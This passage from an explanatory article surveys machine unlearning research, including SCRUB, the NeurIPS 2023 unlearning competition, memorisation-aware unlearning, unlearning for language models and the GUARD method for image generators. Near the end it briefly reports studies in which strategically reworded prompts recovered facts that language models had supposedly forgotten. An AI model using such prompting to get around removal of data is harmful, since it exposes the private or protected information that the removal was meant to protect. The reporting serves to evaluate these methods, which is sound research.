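The ideal error on the forget set is the one a retrained model would make, but finding it by retraining would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues estimated it instead:

1. During training, SCRUB saves a copy of the student after every pass.
2. At the end, it measures the student's error on held-out pictures from the same class as the forget set.
3. It goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

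The reasoning is that the final student has forgotten as much as it is going to, so anything it still gets right on unseen pictures comes from the retain set. If it gets 30% of unseen dog pictures wrong, a model never trained on the forgotten dog pictures should get about 30% of those wrong too.

With the rewind, the attacker's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 58.7%. Retraining the whole model gave 54.0%. A retrained model has never seen the forgotten pictures, so accuracy a few points above 50% does not necessarily mean that anything has leaked. Retraining only the last layers did slightly better in this test, at 53.0%, but was less reliable. When All-CNN had to forget a whole class, the attacker was right 66.5% of the time with last-layer retraining and 52.0% with SCRUB.

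Only one of the four main privacy tests needed the rewind. Rewinding can lower an error that is too high, but it can't help if SCRUB stops before the student has forgotten enough, which the team also observed.

Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind joined the project for the version published at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. He adapted a much stronger attack, LiRA, to unlearning. In LiRA, the attacker trains shadow models to learn how the real model behaves. Hayes trained 256 of them, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and ran each unlearning method on 10,000 different forget sets for each model, or about 2.6 million runs per method. For any picture, the attacker can then compare the distribution of confidence among models that have unlearned it with the distribution among models that were never trained on it. The attacker predicts that the real model belongs to whichever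 group fits it better.

SCRUB resisted this attack better than the other methods tested. However, the team did not use the rewind because the experiment was so large. Instead, they kept only the SCRUB runs whose error on the forget set was close enough to the target, so the result shows how private SCRUB is when that error is near the target. The original models had also memorised their training pictures more than a modern classifier would, because the team turned off data augmentation, the usual practice of varying the pictures during training.

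SCRUB was five to eight times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and two to three times as fast on the face images. The paper leaves larger models and transformers, the type of network used in language models, to future work.

### Deleting rows from a learned database

The database study, *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, by Kurmanji, Eleni Triantafillou and Peter Triantafillou, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the SIGMOD conference in 2024. It covered four tasks. Three came from the DDUp tests and used the same models: DBEst++ for query answers, Naru for row counts and TVAE for artificial rows. The fourth was classification, such as predicting a person's marital status from the other columns.

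A database should still answer questions about deleted data correctly. If a shop deletes its March orders and someone asks how many orders it has from March, the system should answer 0. A model that has properly forgotten the orders will therefore have a low error on questions about them, whereas the bias test for images looked for a high error on forgotten data. The team asked each query model 2,000 questions about the remaining rows and 2,000 about the deleted ones, and looked for low errors on both.

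They compared retraining from scratch with fine-tuning on the remaining rows, NegGrad, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. They also tried updating only the stored statistics, such as the number of rows in the table, while leaving the model alone. These are the results for counts from DBEst++ after they deleted everyone in a certain age range, about 10% of the rows, from the Census dataset:

| Method | Average error, remaining rows | Average error, deleted rows (true count 0) | Speed relative to retraining |
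|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 16.3% | 0.09 | 1 |
| Model left alone | 22.4% | 26.62 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 16.9% | 0.83 | 11.5 |
| NegGrad | 153.3% | 0.00 | 10.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 20.2% | 0.27 | 10.9 |
| SCRUB | 17.4% | 1.94 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning had failed on images and on DDUp's out-of-distribution insertions, but here it did about as well as SCRUB and was three times as fast. It was also among the best methods for Naru and for classification. When the team split a deletion into five smaller ones, fine-tuning's errors did not build up.

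Kurmanji and colleagues suggested that deletion is easier than insertion because deletion adds no new knowledge that could overwrite the old. They also pointed to network size, as their database models had two to five hidden layers and the image classifiers had more than 20. To test this, they had a much shallower image network forget a whole class, and fine-tuning and SCRUB both raised its error on that class to almost 100%. But on CIFAR-5 the shallow network already misclassified 71% of the class before unlearning, so it had little to forget.

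Part of the explanation may be that the total area under a density model's curve is fixed. When fine-tuning raises the curve over the remaining rows, it has to fall somewhere else, most obviously over the deleted rows. An image classifier has no such constraint, so it can still recognise a dog it was meant to forget without getting worse at anything else.

Some of the other results overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. On Census, Naru's error was 10.2% after fine-tuning and 16.9% after retraining, but it was 16.2% when the team left the model unchanged. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from extra training, which would have helped the original model anyway. Naru's method of sampling from the table also makes it return 0 for deleted rows automatically, so it could not have failed that half of the test.

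On the Forest dataset, fine-tuning made TVAE forget very little. The team trained a classifier on TVAE's artificial rows and tested it on the deleted ones. A high score suggests that TVAE still retains information about the deleted rows. The classifier scored 16 out of 100 for accuracy after TVAE was retrained, 29 after it was fine-tuned and 32 with no update. The team could not apply SCRUB to TVAE.

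A model can also give good answers while still retaining information about deleted data. In another Census test, the team deleted only some of the rows within a range. The model they didn't update had an error of 17.7% on counts, not much worse than the retrained model's 15.4%. But it gave the deleted rows an average likelihood of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the retrained model. That difference may not matter to an analyst who only wants the counts, but it matters to someone whose record should be gone. The team therefore recommended checking a model's internal estimates as well as its answers.

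They also tried SISA, which avoids the problem by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and retraining only the models whose data has changed. Retraining leaves out the deleted rows, so no trace of them can remain. On Census, SISA was about eight to ten times as fast as ordinary retraining for the three database tasks. But splitting the data made Naru much less accurate. Its error was 48% after SISA's retraining, compared with 17% for a single retrained model.

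Finally, the team returned to the gap that DDUp had left. They used fine-tuning to remove everyone aged 20 to 30 from a DBEst++ model, then used DDUp to add the same people back. The error on counts rose from 15.1% to 17.1% after the deletion and stayed there after the insertion. So the two methods can work one after the other, at least when the reinserted rows are the same ones that were deleted.

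### SCRUB in other researchers' tests

Other researchers still include SCRUB when they test new attacks and unlearning methods, which reflects its standing in the field but is not evidence that it protects privacy. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (May 2026) attacks three approximate unlearning methods, including SCRUB, on four image datasets. *SMI* (February 2026) uses SCRUB to try out a new way of auditing whether a model has forgotten its data. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares a new method with ten existing ones, including SCRUB, and supplements the older membership inference attacks with U-LiRA. Like Hayes's attack, U-LiRA builds the unlearning step into its shadow models and judges each example separately.

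## Unlearning work after SCRUB, and his public statements

Before SCRUB was published at NeurIPS 2023, Peter Triantafillou was also helping to run the conference's first competition on unlearning. His co-organisers included Meghdad Kurmanji and Kairan Zhao from Warwick, and Eleni Triantafillou and other researchers from Google. They wanted better algorithms and a sounder way to measure forgetting.

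### The NeurIPS competition

The organisers trained an image classifier to sort faces into ten age groups. Entrants had to make it forget some of the people in its training data, who accounted for about 2% of the pictures. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, from September to November 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Eleni Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. Entrants submitted code without ever seeing the pictures or the models. The code had to finish in about a fifth of the time retraining from scratch would take.

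Training involves chance, so two models retrained on the same data differ slightly. The organisers therefore compared groups of models. They ran each entry 512 times and trained another 512 models without the forget set. For each forgotten face, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct age group, then searched for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. If FPR and FNR are the two error rates of that rule, and δ is a small constant, the face gets the score

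ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

When the rule does no better than guessing, both rates are 0.5 and ε is about 0, which is ideal. When both rates are 0.2, ε is about ln 4, or 1.39. A face's points halve with each full 0.5 of ε, so a face with an ε of 1.39 earns a quarter of the maximum. The final score is the average number of points per face multiplied by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one for the retain set and one for new pictures.

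Most of the leading entries first damaged the model and then repaired it. Some reset part of the weights or added random noise to them, then trained on the retain set. One entry removed 99% of the weights and had the best forgetting score, but it dropped more than any other when the organisers took accuracy into account.

Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the field was making progress, because several entries beat the existing methods they tested, including SCRUB. That comparison favours the entrants, who had spent weeks improving their scores on this measure, while the existing methods had been designed for other measures. The task was also narrow, since nearly all the faces to be forgotten came from the most common age group. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the top entries still beat the older methods after light tuning.

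They also found that methods that did about equally well on the usual test of forgetting had very different forgetting scores, which affects much of the earlier research. The test checks whether the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set matches that of a retrained model. But two models can each recognise 86 faces out of 100, for example, and still recognise different faces, or one can be much more confident than the other. SCRUB's rewind relies on the same kind of match, so it can succeed and still leave a model that is easy to tell from a retrained one.

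The organisers' own test takes a lot of computation, and the most thorough version in the paper needs 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Versions that took less computation gave almost the same ranking, although the least demanding one, which the competition had used, underrated one of the leading entries. The organisers noted that there is little point in avoiding one retraining run if checking the result takes hundreds.

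### Which data is hard to forget

Researchers usually choose forget sets at random, which can hide large differences in how hard they are to unlearn. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), Kairan Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues identified two causes of difficulty.

One factor is entanglement, or how far the forget set and the retain set overlap in the model's internal representation. Just before classifying a picture, an image network turns it into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The entanglement score adds up the spread of each set around its own centre, then divides by the average squared distance of the two centres from the centre of all the data. When the score is high, removing one picture tends to disturb its neighbours in the retain set. Every method tested did worse on more entangled sets.

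The other cause is memorisation, a model's retention of a particular example beyond what it would have learned from the rest of the data. The memorisation score of a picture is

Pr(correct | trained with the picture) − Pr(correct | trained without it).

A typical photo of a cat might have a memorisation score close to 0, because the model can learn to recognise it from other cat photos. If models label an odd photo correctly 100% of the time when they have trained on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.7. Most methods performed worse as memorisation rose. Relabelling methods, which train the model on wrong labels for the forget set, showed the opposite pattern. They made the model mislabel ordinary photos that a retrained model would still label correctly.

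Zhao and colleagues responded with RUM, a procedure that splits the forget set into groups with low, medium and high memorisation and unlearns them in turn. They measured the results with a "tug-of-war" score. To calculate it, they found the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and new pictures, subtracted each gap from 1 and multiplied the three numbers. Gaps of 10, 2 and 3 percentage points give a score of 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.86.

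The forget set in the main test had 3,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of three levels of memorisation. SalUn is a relabelling method that changes only the most relevant weights, and L1-sparse fine-tunes the model with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

| Method | CIFAR-10, all at once | CIFAR-10, random thirds | CIFAR-10, split by memorisation | CIFAR-100, all at once | CIFAR-100, split by memorisation |
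|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.883 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.921 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 | 0.545 | 0.614 |

Random splitting worsened the results, so the gain comes from grouping similar pictures. With SalUn, the later rounds repaired the damage the first round had done to ordinary pictures.

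The full version of RUM also picks a method separately for each group. On CIFAR-10 it left the low-memorisation pictures alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group and SalUn for the high one, and scored 0.965. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the methods using earlier results on the same dataset, with forget sets that contained many of the same pictures. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for all three groups, so choosing separately added nothing.

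The tug-of-war score also relies on accuracy gaps, which the competition paper, released the same month, found to be a poor guide to forgetting. Zhao and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack too, but the benefit of splitting by memorisation was less consistent there. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it brought the attack's result no closer to a retrained model's than random splitting did. Leaving ordinary pictures alone is efficient, but it may not satisfy someone who has asked for their photo to be removed, even if the model would behave the same without that photo.

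Computing exact memorisation scores requires training many models with and without each picture. A substitute based on the model's confidence needed less computation and gave similar gains. Zhao and Peter Triantafillou examined several such substitutes in a workshop paper, *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024).

### Memorised text

George-Octavian Bărbulescu, also at Warwick, had worked with Peter Triantafillou on automatic database tuning before they turned to language models. These models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which may expose private details or infringe copyright. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) measured how well a model has memorized a passage by the share of tokens (words or parts of words) it predicts correctly when given the preceding text. Even on passages that were not in its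 training data, a GPT-Neo model scores 30% to 34% on average, because much of language is predictable.

The leading method at the time, gradient ascent (NegGrad in the database study), runs until the average score falls to that level. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou showed that this average can hide large differences between passages. After they used gradient ascent on 32 passages, the average was at or below 33%, but five passages still scored above 60% and eight scored below 10%. A model could still reproduce much of the high-scoring passages. The low-scoring ones are exposed too, because unusually poor predictions can reveal that data was removed, as they did with SCRUB.

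They proposed two methods that treat passages individually. One, selective gradient ascent (SGA), trains in reverse only on passages whose memorization is above a chosen limit, and updates the list of these passages after every round. If no passage is above the limit but average memorization is still too high, SGA continues with the most memorized passages.

Their other method, TAU, builds on task arithmetic, which trains the model a little further on the forget set, records how each weight changes, and then shifts the weight from its original value in the opposite direction. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53, task arithmetic sets it to 0.47. This works badly for text the model has already memorized, because further training hardly changes the weights. TAU therefore runs a few rounds of SGA first.

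The main test removed 16 passages of 200 tokens each, and the results are averages over five such sets. The first number in each cell is how many of the 16 passages ended up at 15% or lower, or at 60% or higher. The second rates the quality of the model's replies in dialogue tests, where higher is better.

| Method | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 13.8 / 10.3 | 16.0 / 12.9 | 16.0 / 11.2 |
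| Gradient ascent | 5.0 / 2.3 | 4.6 / 11.3 | 7.0 / 11.0 |
| SGA | 1.8 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 12.6 | 0.8 / 10.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.2 / 7.2 | 2.0 / 9.6 | 1.6 / 10.0 |
| TAU | 3.4 / 7.4 | 4.0 / 12.5 | 4.0 / 11.3 |

SGA targets outliers directly and, as expected, left the fewest. It did little damage to the two larger models but ruined the smallest model's dialogue, and the two methods based on task arithmetic were much better choices there. None of the methods requires the rest of the training data, which is an advantage for language models because that data is often too large to process again.

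These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the test covers only word-for-word recall. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou pointed out that a model that can no longer reproduce a passage may still link a person to the private facts in it.

### Memorised images

Image generators can also copy their training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), by Zhao, Eleni Triantafillou and Peter Triantafillou, proposes a remedy called GUARD, which acts while the model is generating an image. GUARD leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not unlearning in the usual sense.

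A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. To follow a prompt, it predicts the noise once without the prompt and once with it, then exaggerates the difference. With a memorised prompt, this leads it towards the original training picture. GUARD replaces the usual prediction with

n₀ + s · (n₊ − n₀) − r · (n₋ − n₀).

Here n₀ is the prediction without the prompt, and n₋ is the usual prediction with it. The third prediction, n₊, also uses the prompt but gives less weight to the parts that trigger copying. The numbers s and r set how strongly GUARD steers toward n₊ and away from n₋.

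GUARD finds those triggers by measuring attention, the weight the model gives to each position in the prompt. In memorised prompts, a few positions often get far more attention than the rest. GUARD flags any position whose attention is well above the average, for example by three standard deviations, and reduces its influence. It repeats the check at every step, because the pattern differs between prompts and changes as the image forms.

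The team tested GUARD on Stable Diffusion with prompts known to produce close copies of training pictures. They distinguished near-identical copies from "template" copies, which keep most of the original but vary some details. The figures measure similarity to the training picture, so lower is better.

| Method | Version 1.4, near-identical | Version 1.4, template | Version 2.0, template |
|---|---|---|---|
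| No protection | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Best earlier method | 0.113 | 0.479 | 0.260 |
| Reduced attention only | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.193 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

The best earlier method was different in each column, so GUARD's main advantage is consistency. One of them beat GUARD on version 1.4's template copies, where no method did well. For near-identical copies, GUARD also lowered the score for how well the image fits the prompt from 0.346 to 0.266. The main tests used only memorised prompts, so they give little evidence of its effect on ordinary ones. The memorised pictures also remain in the weights, and anyone running their own copy of the model can leave GUARD out.

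In *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (2025), Ashiq, Peter Triantafillou and colleagues trained image classifiers to give every category about the same probability on chosen pictures. For example, this would prevent an insurer who downloads a skin-disease model from getting a confident cancer diagnosis from a corrupted photo of a birthmark. The researchers say this is not unlearning, because even a model retrained without the photo could make the same wrong diagnosis.

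### Public statements and the policy dispute

Peter Triantafillou's public comments on unlearning date from around the time of the competition. A University of Warwick press release of November 2023 called unlearning "an important tool towards mitigating the risks of AI". In Axios' *Machine forgetting*, published in January 2024, he described a "tug of war" between keeping a network accurate on the remaining data and forgetting the data that people want removed. His Warwick page now lists AI safety, particularly unlearning, among his interests. He appears to have made no public statement on wider AI risk or governance, and to have given no talk or interview about his work in 2025 or 2026.

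Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was more pessimistic in the same article, partly because a model does not store facts separately. He said that where a failure could cause a security catastrophe or a serious breach of privacy, policymakers should assume for now that "mature unlearning technology does not exist".

The two views are compatible, since a tool can reduce a risk without being reliable enough for a law to depend on it. The standard required depends on the use. Seth Neel of Harvard Business School told Axios that in copyright cases it might be enough to stop a model from reproducing a work word for word, even if people could still tell that it had been trained on that work. SGA and GUARD are designed to meet roughly that standard, while Lipton was talking about cases that require the information to be gone.

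For those cases, later evidence mostly supports him. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning cannot serve as a comprehensive safety solution. In July 2025, data protection regulators from around the world were still discussing the technical basics with academics, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Highlights from FPF's July 2025 Technologist Roundtable*. AI firms have claimed that they can remove songs from a model after training, but *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) questions those claims.

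Axios reported in 2024 that a model supposedly stripped of its knowledge of Harry Potter still revealed some of it when researchers reworded their questions. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study that found the same weakness in models that had passed standard tests of forgetting. They revealed the information when researchers changed the questions and prompted them strategically. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered "forgotten" facts in up to 84.3% of tests. The average may be much lower. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, tested six unlearning methods on a small Llama model, using a second model to write and refine the questions.

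Some newer methods do better. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) presents one that leaked no more than a retrained model when researchers sampled its answers repeatedly. An attacker who adapts each question to the last answer may still extract more than repeated sampling does.

Triantafillou also takes these doubts seriously in his own recent work. The GUARD paper says that unlearning methods based on fine-tuning "often lack robustness", and gives this as one reason for controlling what a model generates instead of trying to remove what it has memorised.
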